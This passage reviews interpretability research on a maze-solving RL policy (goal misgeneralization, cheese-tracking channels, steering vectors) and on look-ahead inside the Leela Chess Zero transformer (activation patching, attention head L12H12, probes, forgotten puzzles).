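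More varied training helps. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the mazes, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training. The mouse then found cheese elsewhere more often, but location kept influencing it until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the task in which researchers choose the share of mazes with randomly placed cheese. In the rest, the cheese is in the top-left corner.

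### One picture in, one move out

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so to earn the reward, the mouse had to go to that corner and then find the cheese.

The network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the whole maze and passes it through 15 convolutional layers in three blocks. Each block halves the grid's resolution. Fully connected layers then output probabilities for five actions: the four moves and staying put. Turner, Grietzer and Mini's earlier post of the same title (2023) confirms that the network has no recurrent state.

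The mazes measure up to 25 × 25 squares and contain no loops, so there is only one route between any two squares. The walls and the cheese stay fixed during an episode, so the network's behaviour in a given maze is a list of five action probabilities for each square the mouse could stand on. Mini and colleagues ran the network once for each of these squares and drew the results as a map of arrows.

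This map determines the whole episode, apart from chance. If $P$ is the table of probabilities for moving from each square to each other square, and $p_0$ places the mouse at its start, then the mouse's probable whereabouts after $T$ steps (if it hasn't yet reached the cheese) are

$$p_T = p_0 P^T$$

A similar table for the Sokoban network would also need an entry for every possible hidden state. For the maze network, combining the steps into an episode is easy, and the hard part is explaining why the arrows point where they do.

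### Cheese or corner?

To study the network's behaviour, Mini and colleagues first sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese was outside the training region and there was a *decision square*, a fork where one path leads to the cheese and another to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Unlike the network trained with the cheese in a single fixed corner, this one often leaves the route to the top-right corner to reach the cheese.

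They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict when the mouse would reach the cheese. Using three distances, the regression was 82.4% accurate, cutting the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when each distance was short. The table gives the accuracy after removing distances from the regression.

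| Distance removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Walking distance from the fork to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the fork to the cheese | 81.7% |
| Both distances from the fork | 77.3% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. The two distances from the fork are so closely correlated (0.886) that either can largely replace the other.

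A mouse that moves partly at random has more chances to go astray on a longer walk, so the effect of walking distance needs a further check. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Grietzer and Turner (2023) edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The edits made the mouse less likely to take even the first step towards the cheese, so the length of the walk does affect its choice.

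The influence of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is less certain. Grietzer and Turner found that dropping this distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 test runs, and they describe their evidence for its influence as weak. The paper presents the effect as evidence that visual closeness attracts the mouse. This would be interesting, because a mouse that only cared about reaching the cheese quickly should ignore straight-line distance.

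### Channels that mark the cheese

To find where the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose positive activations followed the cheese when they moved it around a maze. In channel 55, the clearest example, activations are positive near the cheese and negative elsewhere.

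They tested the 11 channels by activation patching. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. In 200 mazes, such a swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze.

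In a second, less clear-cut measurement, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities across all squares in 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels are sensitive to where the cheese was. But about 70% of the change they produce (0.88 out of 1.26) occurs even when the cheese hasn't moved, so they seem to carry other information too. Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels they picked may have an unusually large influence on behaviour, and that the average hides large changes at a few important squares. The second point is reasonable, since there is little to decide at most squares in a corridor. The evidence supports the claim that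 these channels help pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, but not that this is all they do.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues next tried to move the goal without moving the cheese. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square, and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze. Because the network has no memory, the edit has to be made at every step.

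To measure success, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for each target square. If the direct route has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at each step, the score is

$$\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

In 13 × 13 mazes, the geometric mean of the probabilities along the route averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

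These figures are average per-step probabilities, not arrival rates. If the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.65 at every step of a 20-step route, its chance of walking the route without a pause or wrong turn is only about 0.02% ($0.65^{20}$). It may well still arrive eventually, and a mouse that always took the most likely action would arrive every time. The averages also include squares on the way to the top-right corner, which the mouse would often cross without any edit.

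Success depended heavily on the target's location. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the score fell as targets got farther from the path between there and the top-right corner. When the target was far from this path, the mouse often went to the corner instead, and in some mazes its most likely route didn't change. At every distance, the edits still raised the average score above the unedited network's. In a comment on the earlier post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but he had not measured either rate.

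Moving the actual cheese to the target worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking components they didn't find. It probably does, but the edits also only crudely imitate the effect of real cheese on the known channels, since they change one activation per channel and leave the surrounding pattern alone. Copying the full activations of the 11 channels from a run with cheese at the target would separate the two causes, because any remaining gap would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

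The paper describes these channels as goal representations. A reader of the earlier post asked why they should count as part of the mouse's motivation and not just as a record of where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a location that normally moves with the cheese. The channels fit that definition. But the edits change where the network represents the cheese, and they don't show a separate component that makes cheese worth pursuing.

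### Subtracting the cheese

Before they found these channels, the researchers had tried a simpler edit. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse on its starting square both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Writing $A(c, x)$ for the activations at the middle layer with cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, and $A(\varnothing, x)$ for those without cheese, this *cheese vector* is

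$$v = A(c, x_0) - A(\varnothing, x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting square. They then subtracted $v$ from the activations at every step.

At the starting square, the result is true by definition, because $A(c, x_0) - v = A(\varnothing, x_0)$. The network computes exactly what it would without cheese, so a mouse that ignores the cheese there tells us nothing new. Once the mouse has moved, the subtraction gives

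$$A(c, x) - v = A(\varnothing, x) + \big[D(x) - D(x_0)\big], \qquad D(x) = A(c, x) - A(\varnothing, x)$$

$D(x)$ is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at $x$. The edit removes the cheese perfectly if this difference doesn't depend on where the mouse is.

At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting the vector substantially lowered the probability that the mouse would move towards the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect wasn't due to disruption alone. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues illustrate, the mouse behaved as though the cheese were hidden, but in a third it didn't, so the difference $D$ must sometimes depend on the mouse's position.

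Even so, later positions in the same maze are a weaker test than they might seem. The layers up to this point are convolutional, so each activation depends on only part of the image. An activation can contribute to the bracket only if that part includes both the cheese and at least one of the mouse's two positions. For every other activation, the subtraction still removes the cheese exactly. The test is hardest when the mouse is close to the cheese.

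Other mazes are a more informative test because their walls differ. A vector from one maze made the mouse ignore cheese at the same location in another maze. Mini and colleagues report that this works only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, but they judged this from examples and give no success rate. The limit makes sense if the vector mainly encodes a location on the grid. Sixteen activations span 25 squares, so moving the cheese two squares shifts it by a little more than one activation.

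In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner (2023) repeated the subtraction on networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese regions of other sizes. As far as he could judge by eye, it worked in every network that ever took a detour to reach cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the 2 × 2 region.

Another reader, commenting on the earlier post, raised the simplest objection to calling this a change of goal. Subtracting a vector computed from the pixels would just erase the cheese from the picture. The same subtraction halfway through the network may work because the network is still processing the image at that point. The reader suggested trying it at later layers, expecting it to stop working where the network has begun to plan its moves. The transfer results favour this interpretation, because an edit that removed a general attraction to cheese should work wherever the cheese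 is.

### Adding a path to the corner

Turner looked for a second vector. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse goes to the top right more often when a path reaches the extreme corner. Turner therefore took a maze $m$, opened such a path to make a modified maze $m^{+}$, and subtracted the activations:

$$u = A(m^{+}, x_0) - A(m, x_0)$$

The paper's main text prints the two mazes in the opposite order, but its appendix and Turner's post use the order given here. Adding $u$ at the starting square of the original maze exactly reproduces the activations for the modified maze, so the informative tests are again those at later squares and in other mazes.

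In 100 mazes, adding the vector raised the probability of moving towards the corner at decision squares. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes. Adding 0.5 times the vector had a minor effect in one maze and adding the full vector had a strong one, while adding 20 times the vector made the mouse's behaviour incoherent. Adding a vector is a straight-line edit, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that such edits work when the concept itself lies along a straight line.

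The top-right vector also transferred to some other mazes. In one, it drew the mouse to the corner, and in another it made the mouse tend to go up and then right. Vectors from small mazes sometimes led the mouse to the middle of a larger one. The network receives a small maze with padding around it, so the small maze's top right may well correspond to a location nearer the centre of a full-sized maze. If so, this vector also encodes a location more than a general tendency to go to the corner.

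The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector only when added. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it avoid the corner. Turner wrote that he didn't know why. Each vector may approximate an edit to the picture, in which case adding cheese where there already is some, or removing a path that was never there, would have little effect.

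When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had expected the two edits to interfere with each other. If both vectors mainly change what the network registers at particular places, then edits at two separate places are less likely to conflict. The paper's appendix makes a weaker claim than its main text, stating only that the edits "sometimes" don't interfere.

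### Does the mouse keep the same goal?

At every square, the network recomputes how strongly the cheese and the corner attract the mouse, even when the mouse turns off at a fork and walks ten squares to the cheese as if carrying out a decision.

The behavioural statistics suggest that the mouse can still look committed to a goal because its position preserves the effect of earlier choices. Each step towards the cheese shortens the distance to it, which makes another step in that direction more likely. A step towards the corner usually increases that distance and makes a step towards the cheese less likely.

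This is only a plausible account, because the statistics describe choices at one square per maze. Grietzer and Turner point out that such data can't show whether the goal stays the same throughout an episode, and they suspect that the mouse's priorities change with its location. The arrow maps are better evidence because they cover every square. In one maze, the mouse passes three squares from the cheese and continues to the top-right corner.

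The maps also explain why, in some mazes, the mouse ends up in a dead end away from both the cheese and the corner. The arrows around the dead end point into it. Like the memoryless ResNet in Sokoban, this network gains nothing when the mouse returns to the same square, so only a chance move can get the mouse out.

### The missing route

Even if we know that the mouse is heading for the cheese, we still have to explain how the network chooses each move. The cheese may be up and to the right while the only route to it starts by going down. The network has to combine the cheese's location with the layout of the walls, and Turner, Grietzer and Mini wrote in 2023 that they didn't yet deeply understand how its later layers use the cheese-tracking channels.

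A later study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), started near the network's output. It compared pairs of mazes in which a single wall determines which way the mouse must go, and found channels in the last convolutional layer that signal directions. High total activation in channel 121 means "go up", and in channel 73 it means "go right".

These channels are reliable when the cheese is in the training region. At decision squares where channel 73 was high, the mouse went right in 98% of these mazes, and the cheese lay that way. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but the move led to the cheese in only 33% of mazes and to the corner in 65%. The author notes that the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the decision square tends to be closer to the cheese in the first set. Still, the last layers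 respond to the signal the same way in both cases, so the error must arise earlier, where the network computes the direction.

The author then tested the effect of channel 121 over whole episodes, using 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so that the mouse should rarely have to go up. Setting the channel to zero at every step raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of mazes the mouse found the cheese only with the channel set to zero, and in 3.5% it found it only with the channel left alone. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, and it measures arrivals directly, which the redirection scores don't. The author chose mazes where that push is usually harmful, so the result doesn't show that removing the channel would improve the network in general.

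The studies identify some of the network's information about where the cheese is and some of its signals for which way to go, but not the computation that connects them. In Sokoban, researchers found the kernels that extend a route from square to square. The maze network has far fewer opportunities to extend a route this way. Walking between opposite corners of the largest maze takes at least 48 steps, and the network has only 15 convolutional layers for passing information between neighbouring cells, although each cell covers a larger area in later layers. The network might trace routes at this coarser scale, or use rules of thumb that are right often enough for the mouse to recover from its mistakes.

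Researchers could start by finding how the network represents the walls. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that, in a different type of network, particular features encode which squares of a maze connect. If researchers found similar features in the mouse's network, they could add a wall to its internal map and check whether the mouse turns round at the right squares.

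## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Like the maze network, the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has no hidden state. But in chess an opponent changes the board after every move, while the maze stays the same as the mouse walks through it. A good chess move often makes sense only because of what can follow, as when a player gives up a knight to open a line for a rook. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network already represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's. They count each player's turn as one move, so White's move, Black's reply and White's next move make three.

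### The network and the engine around it

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The full engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For positions in this tree, the network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. The search visits moves more often if they have high probabilities or lead to good estimates, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

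Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, without the search. It processes a position once and outputs move probabilities, so any look-ahead has to happen within that single pass. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a later study of the same network, explains that the policy head learns to match the share of visits that a search gave to each move. This training encourages look-ahead because the network has to predict in one pass what the search found by examining many positions.

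The network plays well without search, though estimates of its strength differ. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network and reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Those ratings are far above most amateurs' but below those of the best human players. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network itself on Lichess, with some randomness in its first five moves, it reached ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit.

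A minimal search outside the network still helps. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Leela network on 10,000 puzzles. The network solved 93.5% when it played the policy head's top choice, and 97.2% when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best move.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the board as 64 tokens, one per square, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention weight that determines how much information one square (the query) takes from the other (the key). Each head therefore computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention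 weights, and the whole network computes about 1.5 million.

After the last layer, the policy head scores a move from source square $s$ to target square $t$ using only the final vectors $x_s$ and $x_t$ at those two squares:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A(x_s) \cdot B(x_t)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are small learned networks. The chess network has to gather everything about its next move on that move's squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also store future moves on those moves' squares.

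The original network took the last eight positions as input, but the experiments use slightly altered boards, and it is hard to invent a matching history for each one. The history usually made little difference, though it sometimes changed the output a lot for unclear reasons. Jenner and colleagues therefore finetuned the network to behave the same with or without a history, and ran all their experiments without one. The finetuned version was as strong as the original. Without a history, the current board is its only source of information about what its earlier moves were aiming for.

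### Puzzles that call for look-ahead

In the main example from Jenner and colleagues' paper, White moves a knight to the square g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook move follows.

To find many such positions, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides, at least three moves long. They filtered these with the help of a much weaker network, which has only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

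- The weak network gave none of the player's moves in the line more than 10% probability.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which means the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. In these positions, simple rules of thumb probably fail, Leela succeeds, and the best line is close to forced. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in other positions. When Leela fails a puzzle, it could be following any of many wrong lines, and they wouldn't know which one to look for, so they left those puzzles out.

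The filtering also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, including the knight puzzle, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects Jenner and colleagues found are generally much weaker.

### The rook's square matters before the rook moves

The first experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on an altered board into a run on the original. The alteration has to be subtle, because an obvious one would affect many parts of the network that have nothing to do with look-ahead. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's score for it. From these, they picked the one that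 changed the weak network's output least. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, on the same file (column) as h4, so a piece on h6 could block the rook.

They then patched one square at a time in each layer and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell, where the log odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a move with probability $p$. In the early layers of the knight puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers the largest effect came from h4, and in the late layers from g6, where the policy head reads the score for the knight's move.

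The same pattern held across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the target of the first move and the altered square, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55 (61 squares were compared), which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when it differed from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. The second suggestion makes sense for a sacrifice, because a knight on g6 is worth more if the opponent doesn't capture it.

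Patching shows that the network's choice of knight move depends on information at h4, but not what that information is. It could be a fact about the current board, such as whether the file is open, rather than a representation of the rook's next move.

### From h4 back to g6

To find out how information from h4 could affect the knight's move, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one with the first move's target square as the query and the third move's target square as the key. In the knight puzzle, this weight determines how much information moves from h4 to g6.

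Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one, although this happens within one forward pass. The timing fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

In just over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single weight to zero cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5. A fall of 1.5 would take a move from 50% to 18%, which is a large effect for changing one number out of 1.5 million. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, the effect of removing the single weight was smaller than 1.5, so the network must often have other ways to arrive at the move. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different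 square, removing the single weight had less effect than removing all the others. L12H12 is therefore good evidence of a mechanism for sacrifices like the knight's, but not for look-ahead in general.

The network also has to compute what a rook on h4 would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. They left out pawns, which capture differently from how they move, and kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles. They found at most a handful of heads for queens and suspect that the network combines rook and bishop heads instead.

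They tested these *piece movement heads* by taking the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocking information from that move's target square. In the knight puzzle, they stopped every square except d4, where the rook starts, from taking information from h4 through the rook heads. The network can then still represent the rook's move to h4, but it has difficulty working out what the rook would do there.

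The researchers ran this test on puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that there was something left to work out. The knight puzzle, which illustrates the edit, isn't in this group because it ends in checkmate on the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

These controls make the test stronger evidence of look-ahead than patching whole squares. If h4 mattered only because of something about the present board, blocking the rook heads should have about the same effect as blocking the bishop heads. But piece movement heads probably have simpler uses too, so some of the loss may come from information about pieces already in place.

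### Reading out the third move

The last line of evidence comes from a probe that Jenner and colleagues modelled on L12H12. It is *bilinear*, which means that it scores pairs of squares instead of reading each square separately. If $t_1$ is the target of the first move and $x_y$ stands for the activations at square $y$, the probability that the third move's target $t_3$ is $y$ is

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U x_y) \cdot (V x_{t_1}) + c\big)$$

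Here $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax converts the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe takes g6 from the network's choice of move, scores every square paired with it, and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the rook will come from.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted the third move's target square most accurately after layer 12, at 92%, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test on 23,601 puzzles they selected by the same criteria and got 90%. The probe's success makes it less likely that h4 matters only for some unrelated reason, because the activations encode h4 as the square where White's next move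 will land.

A probe on the first position can also predict what the network will play on its next turn if the opponent replies as expected. After the knight move and the pawn's capture, the network receives a new board, computes everything again and chooses the rook move. But the filtering guarantees much of the agreement between the probe's prediction and this later move, since Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles where Leela gives every later move by the player a probability of at least 50%. The 92% therefore does not estimate how often the network goes on to play a line it has represented.

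The interventions provide even less evidence about later steps, because the researchers scored only the first move. An edit to the first position can affect the next one only by changing which move the network plays. If someone suppressed the information at h4 and the network moved the knight to g6 anyway, it would compute its next move from an unedited board and could find the checkmate as usual.

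### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network, using longer lines of moves. Cruz grouped the puzzles by the squares the moves land on, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight puzzle belongs to group 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. A line whose three moves land on three different squares belongs to group 123.

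In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the target square of the fifth move lowered the odds of the correct first move. The effect was large in group 11223, where the player offers two pieces in a row and then moves elsewhere, and barely visible in group 11233, where the fifth move captures on the square the opponent has just moved to.

Cruz found the same ordering for the third move. A future move matters most when the opponent has just captured on the square where the player last moved, and least when it captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Head L12H12 follows a similar rule. In group 11223, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. The network thus seems to use some of the same parts for moves at different distances, although there are exceptions. In group 12334, for example, the head mostly carries information from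 the third move's square, although the rule predicts the fifth's.

The evidence for the fifth move is fairly convincing in some groups, but the evidence for the seventh is much thinner. Cruz tested the seventh move on about 2,200 puzzles, with a looser filter that let the weak network give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe for it did only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. These results show at most a faint trace of the move. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead but that this is near its limit. Four of those seven moves are the network's own, including the one it is about to play, and three are the opponent's replies.

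Cruz's probes could also predict the opponent's future moves with high accuracy, so the network represents these moves even though patching their squares had no strong effect.

In group 112, L12H12 matters much more when the third move gives checkmate than when it doesn't. In some longer lines without checkmate, a different head, L12H17, seems to play a similar role. In groups 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. The knight puzzle, a sacrifice followed by checkmate, is the kind of position where the known mechanism is easiest to see, so conclusions from it may not apply to quieter positions.

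### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues looked for one line of play in each position. To find out whether the network follows more than one, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for positions where Leela gives two first moves at least 30% each and is confident about how play would continue after either. The player's moves also had to land on four different squares, and the best line couldn't end in checkmate. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

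Disturbing the square of the third move in either line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. If the network looked ahead along only one line, disturbing the other line's square should make no difference. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single line, and the four groups of puzzles in the detailed results contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples.

This is evidence that the network represents both lines, but not that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves have to add up to one, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores of the two first moves and all other moves are negligible, then

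$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_B - z_A}}$$

With equal scores, each move has a probability of 50%. If the disturbance lowers $z_B$ by 0.5, $p_A$ rises to 62%, even though nothing about line A has changed. Each line may therefore affect only the score of its own first move, without interacting with the other line before the output. L12H12 fits this account, since in these puzzles it carries information within each line but not noticeably between them. In Sokoban, by contrast, competing routes suppress each other inside the network.

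Cruz's results partly meet the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues used for Sokoban, because two lines are present in the network at once and each affects its choice of move. The results don't show that the network evaluates the positions at the end of those lines. They also come from positions where the network gives two moves nearly equal probability, while a search program typically examines many lines that it then rejects. A better test of search would be to look for traces of a tempting but bad move to which the network gives almost no probability.

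### Look-ahead or stored patterns?

Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Leela may have learned from a huge number of games that a knight sacrifice on g6 is strong when a rook can reach h4. That pattern would involve both squares, so patching h4 would disrupt it, an attention head might well connect the two squares, and a probe could read one from the other.

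The piece movement heads and the reuse of L12H12 for different moves are evidence against an extreme version of this idea, in which the network stores every combination separately. They suggest that the network has general parts that work in many positions. But general parts can also help recognise patterns, so the difference may be one of degree. Cruz proposes testing the network on positions unlike those in training, or on chess with slightly different rules, where stored patterns should help less.

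A more precise description of how the network looks ahead would also help, but Jenner and colleagues say they don't have one. They know that L12H12 often connects g6 to h4, but not how the network determines that h4 is the right square. Part of each attention weight comes from a module that takes in the whole board, and they didn't study how it contributes. In Sokoban, researchers identified the kernels that extend a route by one square, but nobody has found an equivalent rule that extends a line of play by one move.

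It is also unclear how general the findings are, because Jenner, Cruz, Sandmann and their colleagues all ran their causal tests on the same trained network. Larger networks are available. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, which also has 15 layers and one token per square, so the same tests should be possible on it.

In a newer Leela network, Monroe and colleagues found a head that follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game. It resembles the piece movement heads, but they call their findings preliminary and leave the question of how attention supports planning to later work. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions an ablation study of Maia-3, a related network that predicts human moves, in which one head suppresses aimless knight moves. That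 result is about choosing the current move, not representing later ones. Nobody seems to have repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on a newer Leela network, so it is unclear whether this kind of training regularly produces heads like L12H12 or whether that head is peculiar to one network.

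## When the chess network finds the right move but plays another

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela often represents the winning line in puzzles it fails too, and that the right move even ranks first partway through the network before another move replaces it. The first version of their paper, from August 2025, described how the network's preferences among moves change from layer to layer. The 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, focuses on why the network drops correct moves.

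### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally outputs move probabilities only after its last layer. To see which move would rank highest after each earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues adapted the *logit lens*, a technique from research on language models. The lens passes the activations after a chosen layer to the output stage as though the later layers had contributed nothing.

Each of Leela's layers has two sublayers: the attention heads and then a feed-forward network, which processes each square separately. Both add their output to the existing activations. Transformers also contain normalization steps, $N$, which rescale the activations, and these steps come at different points in different designs. If $F$ is a sublayer and $x$ the activations at one square, the update is

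$$x_{\text{new}} = x + F(N(x)) \quad \text{(most language models)}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = N(\alpha x + F(x)) \quad \text{(Leela)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. In the first design, setting $F$ to zero leaves $x$ unchanged, so skipping the later layers is harmless. In Leela, setting $F$ to zero still leaves a normalization. Skipping the layer altogether would leave out rescaling that the policy head expects.

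The researchers therefore set every later sublayer's output to zero but kept the later normalizations and their learned scales. They removed the learned constants that normalization adds, treating them as contributions from later layers. Keeping these constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Other versions of the lens train a small decoder for each layer to imitate the final output. That would tend to hide the disagreements between earlier layers and the final output, which the researchers wanted to study.

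The resulting policies can play chess, and those from deeper layers are mostly stronger. In a tournament among them, the policy read before the first layer was rated 351. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and the rating was 1117 at layer 11, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

The choice of move changes much less smoothly. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice on g3, the knight move first ranks highest at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A queen check that loses the queen ranks highest at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move ranks highest at layer 12, with 52%. The knight move then regains first place and ends with a probability of 88%.

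### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected these puzzles with much the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, though their reported thresholds are stricter. A weak network had to give the correct first move less than 5% probability and the opponent's reply more than 70%. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the line reached that move.

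The filter produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The network therefore loses the correct move in about 27% of the puzzles where that move ranks first at some layer. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, including smaller ones.

The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3% of them. In some puzzles, the correct move loses by a small margin. In one, the probability of a queen sacrifice falls from 57.0% at layer 13 to 36.0% in the final output, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%.

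A weakness of the definition is that a move can rank first at an early layer for a bad reason. Early layers play poorly and tend to favour aggressive moves, so they sometimes rank a winning sacrifice first without having computed why it wins. Only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles still have the correct move in first place at layer 13, after most of the look-ahead, and these are the more convincing examples of the network finding a solution and then losing it.

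In forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player an average 21.6% chance of winning from the original position, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the correct move, the figure for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. When the researchers compared the positions that different moves lead to, the value head favoured the one after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This comparison requires running the network again after the move has been made, so it shows that the network can recognise a good position one move later, not that its value head had identified the win in advance.

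### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests on forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square lowered the odds of the correct first move further than 95% of patches to random squares did. It was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. Probes identified the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

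The attention head L12H12 was also active. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing just the weight that runs from the third move's square to the first move's square had a larger effect than removing all 4,095 of the head's other weights together.

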